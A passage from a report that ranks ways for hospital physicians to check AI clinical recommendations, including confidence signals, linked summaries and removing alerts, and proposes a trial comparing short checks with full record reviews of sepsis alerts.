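| 5. Linked summaries | Should expose false statements but not omissions | Could save hours of reading | Links not tested in the studies above |
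| 6. Leaving confident cases to AI | Depends on whether its confidence is justified | Removes some checks entirely | A proposal based on chest X-rays |

Removing alerts doesn't fit this ranking because it makes some checks unnecessary without improving the rest. It has the best evidence of saving time in a working hospital, and managers can combine it with any other option.

The confidence signals rank first because physicians did better with them when some of the advice was wrong. They would rank lower if the lights often stayed orange or green for errors that language models make on their own. A hospital could test this by rating a sample of old recommendations whose outcomes it knows.

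Only the study of AICare had clinicians work from real records that covered many visits, and even those contained no notes. None of these experiments compared a short check with a full review of a whole record, so they can't show that a short check catches as much. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning each sepsis alert to a short check or a full review, then having someone else read every record for decisive facts the physician missed. If physicians missed a decisive fact in 2% of short checks and 1% of full reviews, the hospital would need about 2,300 alerts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The full reviews alone would take around 380 hours.
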